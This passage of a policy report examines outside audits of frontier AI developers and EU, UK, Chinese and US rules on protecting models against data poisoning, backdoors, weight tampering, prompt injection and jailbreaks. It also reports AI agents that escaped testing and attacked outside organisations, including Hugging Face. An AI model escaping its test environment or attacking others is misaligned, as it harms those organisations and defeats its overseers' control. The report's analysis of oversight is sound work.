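| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and some staff |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

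METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope. Transluce may return for about eight weeks in early 2027, when it would also see how test results affect decisions to release a model.

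Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

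This last rule would hardly weaken a technical finding. If an engineer mentioned an emergency account, an auditor with suitable access could test the account and report the result. The auditor would find it much harder to prove independently that a manager had told staff to skip a review.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire plans to publish what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. To thezvi, this looks like contract work, which may be very useful to OpenAI without being an independent check. Thezvi's post also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined.

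Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators access like an employee's, but OpenAI's agreements with its assessors fall short of that. They are brief, they don't include OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none covers whether the company follows its own safety commitments. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they meet. It can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

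OpenAI says its rules balance deep access for auditors against security and confidentiality, and that the field has no standard terms yet. Some limits on access are reasonable, since attackers could get in through auditors' logins. But a company that chooses its own auditors can use that choice to hide a weakness, without redacting anything.

The agreements also contain little about defence against outsiders. Apollo might detect a secret loyalty, because a model that serves someone else would be working covertly against its developer. Goodfire's methods might also reveal planted behaviour. But none of the projects, as OpenAI describes them, is designed to test whether an attacker could poison the training data, replace the weights, hide instructions in an email or jailbreak the deployed product.

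### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in such evaluators. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first arrangement. Faculty would attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

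Anthropic had expanded its arrangement with METR by mid-October, giving six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover.

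Anthropic described its other partnerships as being at an early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights. It planned three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons.
- In the second, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
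- METR is in the third, which adds employee-like access to similar publication rights.

A month after the pledge, Anthropic had carried it out for one group of six people. These terms are still better than any that OpenAI announced in November. But METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Keeping customer data private is sensible, but some of the best evidence of real jailbreaks and prompt injections is in customers' conversations, so someone else would have to examine it.

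Security specialists disagreed about how much six people could do. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and compared them with the large rotating teams that examine big banks. Both men work for security companies, but Krell's point about volume is hard to dismiss. Six people could investigate a few questions well, but they couldn't also check every training run, supplier and change to the serving code.

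### More money than people or time

Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. The Accenture deal also suggests that money is not the main shortage. If both companies spend what they expect, together they will spend an average of at least $400 million a year. An AAL-2 audit costs at least $1 million, according to Brundage and colleagues, so $400 million would pay for up to 400 audits a year, and only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models.

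Hatheway writes that most researchers able to evaluate the leading AI systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. Accenture can train security consultants to follow a checklist fairly quickly, but training someone to recognise a poisoned dataset is likely to take longer.

Evaluators also get little time. WAMC's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

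Other tests have been similarly short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists examples in which METR had two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026. These were evaluations of finished or nearly finished models, which can be quicker than audits of a company's practices, but an attacker who plans to hide a backdoor may have months to do it.

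The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had the same shortage. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and ended up with six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. More automation might let a small team read every log, but it can't yet replace enough researchers to make up for the team's size.

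### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the alleged violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates models. The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected that the three researchers had leaked details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, and its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. METR had contracted Greenblatt for the Hugging Face inquiry, and OpenAI had put Korbak on the team working with METR. Some of the researchers had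 set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear.

Korbak and Balesni both link their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak says OpenAI told him that he had broken its trust by dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. In Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he says that talking to METR was his job. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Both deny sharing confidential information. Greenblatt denies being the source of a leak to the press.

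Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The spokeswoman said that using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the firings. The company has not publicly explained what information it believes they mishandled, and the three say they never got a written explanation, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

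OpenAI has a legitimate reason to control its employees' conversations with outside evaluators, because a spy could pose as an evaluator. But auditors depend on employees speaking openly, and Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties.

He wants companies to set clear rules for contact with auditors. The rules could name approved channels, list what staff may discuss and let an auditor request more. They should also let auditors interview staff in private, as METR proposed in October. If a company's security team can read every interview, an engineer at the bank's supplier may not mention the shared administrator account, even if the rules allow it.

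### When the audited company chooses and pays

Suppose the supplier pays its auditor $1 million a year, and the auditor thinks a damaging report would lower the chance of renewal from 90% to 40%. Publishing the report would then cost the auditor an expected $500,000 in next year's fees. The auditor may still be honest, but the contract gives it a financial reason to soften its conclusions. The supplier can also get a softer report without anyone acting dishonestly, by choosing an auditor that is already lenient.

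An auditor that refuses payment from AI developers can still have a conflict of interest, because it can lose access to their models. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but it discloses that access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

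Accenture has a more obvious conflict. Anthropic pays it for the evaluations, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A harsh report on Claude could hurt a product that Accenture helps to sell. WAMC reports that NPR found no mention of this potential conflict in the companies' press releases.

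### Possible remedies

More than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, set out minimum conditions for evaluators' independence in a public letter in September. The letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, says AI developers should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. A strict ban on other business would be fairly easy to check, but it would exclude some of the large firms that could supply staff quickly. A compromise could let such a firm lend specialists to an audit while someone without a commercial interest wrote the conclusions.

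Auditors would depend less on the developers they audit for money if each developer paid into a common fund that paid auditors at fixed rates. Anthropic, itself a developer, says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Pooling would help much less if developers still chose their auditors, because lenient auditors would get more work.

Someone other than the supplier therefore has to choose the auditor. A regulator could draw one at random from an approved list, after removing those with conflicts of interest, so that the supplier could no longer reward a friendly auditor with another contract. But the regulator would need enough expertise to judge which auditors are competent. There would also need to be enough auditors to choose from. If only three groups could do the work and two had ties to the supplier, only one would be left to draw.

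Rotating auditors limits how long one auditor can become attached to a client, and a new team may notice what the last one missed. But rotation also loses knowledge of complicated systems, and a new auditor might spend the first months learning how the supplier's deployment software works. Keeping a few of the previous auditors for an overlapping period would help, though auditors are scarce and this would occupy more of them.

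Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move from AI companies to auditors or from auditors to AI companies. These would stop former employees from auditing their old colleagues too soon, and stop auditors from going easy on a future employer. They would again shrink the pool of auditors. The founders of METR and AVERI both came from OpenAI, and a long ban on everyone with such experience would exclude many of the people who know what to look for.

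Liability could give auditors a reason to be careful even when a client wants a quick approval. A bank that lost money by relying on a negligent report might be able to sue the auditor. The risk of lawsuits could also drive small non-profits out of the field or lead them to write reports too vague to be wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith auditing that follows established best practices, while ensuring that someone remains liable. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, based on the PCAOB, which oversees the firms that audit US public companies.

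Little evidence exists yet on how well any of these measures would work for AI. The Boeing surveys found pressure from management but don't show whether pooled fees or random assignment would remove it. A sensible trial would assign auditors at random to some developers, let other developers choose their own, and have a separate team recheck a sample of the findings from both groups.

Publication rights need less preparation because companies can already grant them by contract, as Anthropic has done for METR. A deadline would stop a company from delaying an embarrassing report until it had replaced the model. Auditors should also disclose who paid them, who chose the staff they interviewed, and what they asked to see but could not.

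An evaluator can still be too weak to insist on such terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" because they can nearly dictate the conditions. He thinks the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

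## Legal duties in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The European Union already has a law somewhat like the one Kokotajlo wants. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, says the EU AI Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory text in the European Commission's online edition, calls for adversarial testing through "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate, so a developer could argue that testing by its own staff is sometimes enough.

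Two articles of the Act deal with protection against attackers. Article 15 applies to AI systems with sensitive uses, and Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models.

### High-risk systems

The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not helping programmers. If a bank used the model behind its coding assistant to decide who gets a loan, the loan system would normally be high-risk.

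Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components (which the Act calls model poisoning), and inputs designed to make the model err.

The general wording of Article 15 seems to cover prompt injection without naming it, because an applicant who hides instructions in a loan application is an outsider trying to alter the system's output. It is less clear whether the article covers jailbreaks, because a bank employee who attempts one with a valid login is not obviously an unauthorised third party. However, a jailbreak might count as an input designed to cause a mistake.

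The article sets no maximum failure rate and only requires security measures to suit the circumstances and the risks. This is sensible if David C is right that developers can't fully prevent prompt injection, because a bank could comply by limiting what a manipulated model can do. But the bank and its supplier could disagree about what is appropriate, and they would have no set figure to refer to.

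These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore start using a loan system in November 2027 and keep it outside Article 15 for years, even if nobody had tested it for a backdoor.

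### Harmonised standards

One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards for high-risk systems were late. These are European standards that the Commission requests in support of a particular law. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. A regulator can still challenge the company, but has to show that following the standard was not enough. A company can also choose another method, but then has to justify it.

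CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting a cybersecurity standard to support Article 15. It could give auditors something more definite to check than "appropriate" measures. But the Omnibus sets fixed dates for the duties, so they will start even if the standard isn't ready.

ETSI's AI security standard doesn't fill this gap. A company that follows the standard has useful evidence that it took care, but there is no sign that compliance creates a presumption of conformity.

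### Whether Article 55 covers manipulation

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't specify whether "protection" means keeping the model secret, keeping it unaltered, or both.

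*Recital 115* of the EU AI Act makes it fairly clear that Article 55 covers manipulation of deployed models as well as theft. Recitals don't create duties on their own, but they explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it. This one lists model theft, accidental leaks, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and "circumvention of safety measures" as risks providers should consider, and suggests securing algorithms, servers and data sets as well as weights. Someone who replaces a deployed model's weights has gained unauthorised access, and someone who jailbreaks it has circumvented its safety measures. If Article 55 covered only theft, much of the recital would have no purpose.

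The recital covers the other attacks less well. Securing a data set stops an intruder from altering it but doesn't help if a page was already poisoned when the developer collected it. The recital covers instructions hidden in emails or websites only if they count as a cyberattack or a way around safety measures.

The recital also links this protection to systemic risks, which limits it by scale. A backdoor in a model used by thousands of companies could plausibly pose such a risk, but a malicious instruction inserted into one bank's system prompt probably would not, however much the bank lost.

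The table compares the two articles with the security commitment in the EU's Code of Practice, which many developers use to show that they comply with Article 55.

| Point of entry | Article 15 | Article 55, read with Recital 115 | Code's security commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Names data poisoning | Suggests securing data sets | Includes checks for tampering |
| Weights, code and system prompts | Names poisoned components, and covers outsiders who alter outputs | Covers cyberattacks and unauthorised access | Covers unauthorised access, with most detail on weights |
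| Text the model reads | Covered only by general wording | Not named | Not named |
| Users' requests | Covers inputs designed to cause mistakes | Covers circumvention of safety measures | Left to a separate commitment on safety measures |

### What the Code of Practice asks for

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and signing it is voluntary. In Commitment 6, which covers security, signatories promise adequate protection against risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

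A signatory first sets a security goal that identifies the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes such a group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The group has major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This is close to the attacker in the first level of the integrity standard that Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write. The Code defines insiders broadly, to include senior managers and spies who have infiltrated the company.

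The signatory then chooses measures to meet its goal. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the requirements cover cybersecurity, physical security and insider risk. The Code's list includes access controls, encryption of the weights, background checks and simulated attacks. Most of these measures protect the weights from being copied, but the section on insiders also calls for checking training data for signs of tampering. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

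The Code also provides for outside security reviews where appropriate. It defines an "independent external" party as one that does not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or for management, and that reaches its conclusions free from the signatory's control. A strict reading could exclude a firm such as Accenture, which expects to do a lot of paid work with Anthropic. Accenture could reply that being paid for a contract does not make it dependent on the client.

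The weakest part of Commitment 6 is an exemption for any model less capable than at least one model that people can already download. The exemption makes some sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one, but none for tampering. If the bank's assistant ran on a slightly outdated model, the existence of a better free model would not make it any harder to plant a backdoor in the assistant.

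The exemption could apply soon after a model's release. In AISI's cyber tests, the best open-weight models were about half a year behind closed ones. If the gap were similar for other abilities, a developer could stop applying the commitment to a model that customers were still using. The detailed promises would then no longer apply, although Article 55 itself would for as long as the model posed a systemic risk.

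### What signing gives a company

Companies that sign the Code have an accepted way to demonstrate compliance. Providers may rely on codes of practice until a harmonised standard exists for Article 55, and the European Commission and member states have confirmed that this Code is adequate for the purpose. Companies that don't sign can use other methods but must show that those methods are adequate.

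This gives less protection than a harmonised standard would. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could still find that a signatory had not complied. Customers can also learn little from a signature about how far a company has got with the work. The bank should ask its supplier which attackers its security goal covers, whether it treats the bank's model as exempt, and who carried out the latest outside review.

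### Reporting an attack

Article 55 also requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code turns this into deadlines for a first report, which run from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
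| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Reasonable suspicion is enough to start the reporting period. While the incident is unresolved, the developer updates its report at least every four weeks, then sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report includes the inputs that contributed to the incident and any safeguards that failed, which would help investigators distinguish a jailbreak from a backdoor.

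Suppose a backdoor in the bank's coding assistant let criminals into its payment system. If this amounted to a serious breach, the developer would have five days to report it, but the five days would start only when the backdoor was discovered, which took nine months in Banerjee and Aarne's imagined case. An attack caught before it did harm would be a near miss, with no deadline of its own. Signatories only have to report patterns of near misses connected to a serious incident, so regulators could remain unaware of a method that had failed at one developer and might succeed at another.

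### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model if the documents are insufficient, require the company to fix problems, and in serious cases restrict the model's availability in the EU.

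The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million, which is large compared with the cost of even the most thorough audit that Brundage and colleagues propose.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

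Virkkunen described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' security recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. She said the main concern was preventing people or AI from stealing a model. Euractiv doesn't report any questions about poisoned data, altered weights or changes to system prompts, though the Commission may have asked some. Developers' answers about monitoring might still include some information about jailbreaks.

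A separate set of requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Euractiv reports that many had published only a sketchy one or none. Even a good summary would probably lack the detail needed to trace a poisoned document. But if companies won't describe their data in outline, regulators can hardly assume they keep the detailed source records needed for an investigation.

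Companies that use someone else's model can also start an inquiry. If the bank built its own assistant on a developer's model, it would have a legal right to complain to the AI Office that the developer had broken the Act. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for such companies, so an engineer who knew about a shared administrator account could report it directly.

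### When agents escape during testing

The first serious test of these powers involves agents that attacked outside organisations with no outsider directing them, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them. But in November, Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and still had no overall picture. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A reporting rule can't help much then, or when a developer has failed to notice a backdoor.

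She said the AI Office had sent the two companies further questions on 6 November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices in response.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings, possibly before the end of the year or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

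The companies may have a defence, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as quoted in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official took a different view in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market.

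The lawyers' reading is closer to the definition's wording, which contains no exception for models that escape. The Commission can point to Recital 115, which calls for providers to report serious incidents caused by a model's development, and Recital 114, which calls for evaluations before a model first goes on the market. These passages make little sense if the Act has no effect before release. But a recital can't override a definition, so a court might still side with the companies.

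*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exclusion would be hard to apply to it, even though the incident happened during a test. Bloomberg's sources suggest another approach, treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

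For manipulation, the dispute matters most when a company uses a model only internally. An attacker might plant a backdoor in an unreleased coding agent that writes software for the developer's other models. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office might have no power over that agent's security, although it could still investigate the released models whose code the agent had corrupted. The dispute matters less if the attacker poisons a model that later goes on sale, because the Act covers the model once it is released, and the AI Office can then ask how the developer protected its training.

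### Getting hold of the models

The AI Office needs access to a developer's models to check the developer's answers. In May 2026, before the enforcement powers took effect, it depended on developers offering that access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had met the Commission four or five times about Mythos but had not agreed to any access.

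The AI Office can now demand access, but the spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg indicates it had not yet used this power against OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents. Limited staffing may be part of the reason. Stan reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people in July, and these staff would need the same mix of AI and security skills as any other auditor. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, and a panel of outside scientists supports its work.

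Several civil society groups, along with researchers and two members of the European Parliament, consider this insufficient. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they argue that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. This criticism seems fair, because a developer can describe its approval system completely and honestly without knowing that an emergency account bypasses it. A regulator who only reads the description won't find the account either.

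Giving the Commission access to a model also creates a risk. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect a model it received, a spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no details. If officials only query the model through an API, an intruder who stole their login could look for jailbreaks but not alter the model. The risk would be greater if the Commission held a copy of the weights.

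### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's Article 55. The government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. It is clearer about manipulation than Article 55 because it identifies data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as risks that set AI apart from ordinary software. Its influence is mainly indirect, through the ETSI standard based on it and customers who write its requirements into their contracts.

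The AI Security Institute has no statutory powers either. It is part of a government department and not a regulator, so it can't inspect a company's servers or compel the company to hand over a model or delay a release. It tests models with the developers' consent.

This arrangement has had some success. In May, when the Commission was still negotiating over Mythos, AISI was the only public body that had tested the model directly. AISI's tests also gave OpenAI a chance to fix jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 before release. Developers may cooperate more readily with an institute that has technical expertise and can't fine them.

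The disadvantage appears when a company doesn't provide what the testers need, as when AISI could not verify OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.5. In principle, a regulator with the AI Office's powers could have demanded the final version and made the release conditional on another test. AISI's testing also gives the bank no assurance about its own assistant, because the institute doesn't certify products or check how a supplier controls its system prompts.

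### China

China requires some checks before launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. Providers must use training data from lawful sources and work to improve its accuracy and diversity. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

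The provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm, so the requirement doesn't guarantee an independent audit. Officials can inspect the service afterwards, and the provider must then explain where its training data came from, how much it used and how its staff labelled it. This information is useful for investigating poisoning.

However, the rules on data mainly cover prohibited content. In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told providers to reject a data source if more than 5% of its content was illegal or harmful. Sampling a few thousand documents can show whether a source exceeds that limit, but it would almost certainly miss a backdoor planted with as few documents as Souly and colleagues used. An attacker's code samples might also contain nothing a censor would object to.

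A coding assistant that a Chinese bank provided only to its own engineers would probably fall outside the Interim Measures, which exempt companies that don't offer a service to the public. The bank would then have to rely on China's general cybersecurity laws and on its contract with the supplier.

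## Laws and bills in the United States

The United States has no federal law comparable to the EU AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on the most advanced AI models, and a bill in Congress would replace much of what they require. The state laws and the bill are mainly about preventing catastrophes, so they offer only limited protection to a bank worried about its coding assistant.

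### California's SB 53

California's law, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who have trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The clause covers both tampering and theft, whether by outsiders or employees. But it sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by describing weak security and following that description.

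The law doesn't define "unreleased". The word could refer to any weights the public can't download, including those of a model that customers use over the internet. It could also refer only to the weights of models that are not yet on the market. In that case the duty would end on launch day and wouldn't apply to the bank's assistant.

The first reading is more convincing. The law has its own term, "deploy", for making a model available to others, and legislators could have used it here if they had meant only models before launch. It would also be odd to stop protecting weights just when many people started relying on them. Still, a developer accused of neglecting a deployed model could argue for the narrower reading.

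On either reading, the clause protects only weights. It doesn't cover an unauthorised change to a system prompt, like the one at xAI, or malicious code in the surrounding software, like the code at Amazon. Poisoned data changes the weights, but through a training run that the developer authorised, so the result is hard to call an unauthorised modification.

SB 53 deals with some jailbreaks indirectly, because the framework must also explain how the developer reduces catastrophic risks. These include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which jailbreaks can get a model to provide. Cyberattacks count only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, so the law may not cover a jailbreak that only helps a human hacker. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more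 than $1 billion in damage, a threshold that few attacks on one bank would meet.

The reporting rule is narrower still, because tampering with weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an intruder replaced the coding assistant's weights and thieves used the faulty code it wrote to steal $200 million, the developer would probably not have to report the tampering to the state. Developers have 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

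The law requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require an outside audit. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. This makes published commitments legally enforceable, which also gives companies a reason to commit to less.

The attorney general is unlikely to learn of a broken promise without help from inside the company. SB 53 therefore protects employees who report violations and whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If the bank's supplier promised in its framework that two people would approve every change to the weights, a security engineer with those duties could report an emergency account that bypassed the rule, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. An engineer in another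 department might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

California legislators have also proposed SB 813, on independent verifiers, and AB 1405, on a registry of AI auditors.

### New York and Illinois

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the same duty as in California's law to explain how a developer secures "unreleased model weights", so it is also unclear whether New York's duty covers deployed models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

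The RAISE Act uses the same computing threshold and applies to developers that make their models available in New York. It doesn't cover companies that only use or host other developers' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If the bank's supplier had built the coding assistant on another firm's model, it would therefore have no duties under the act, even though it would control the system prompt and decide what the assistant could read and do.

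MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. Large developers must also file disclosure statements with a state office and help fund it.

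Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect at the start of 2027. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

A compliance auditor checks whether a company did what it was supposed to do, not whether that was enough. Such an audit would still be useful if the supplier had promised two-person approval, because the auditor could look for the emergency account. It would be much less useful if the supplier had promised only "appropriate" controls. The delay until 2028 gives developers time to prepare and auditors time to find staff, but several generations of models will probably come out before the first audit.

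Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) says that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours. As in California, the limit is 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Developers must also send the agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which could include an unreleased agent that writes software for other models.

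### Federal action without a statute

The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary cooperation. CAISI works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Voluntary testing can find serious flaws, as CAISI showed with ChatGPT Agent, but a developer can refuse a test or limit what the testers see.

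In September, the White House and several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. A company that broke it would face no legal penalty, and a customer such as the bank could not enforce it.

The administration was less accommodating in June, when it took action against Anthropic's models because users could bypass their safeguards. Critics objected that it was holding developers to unpublished requirements.

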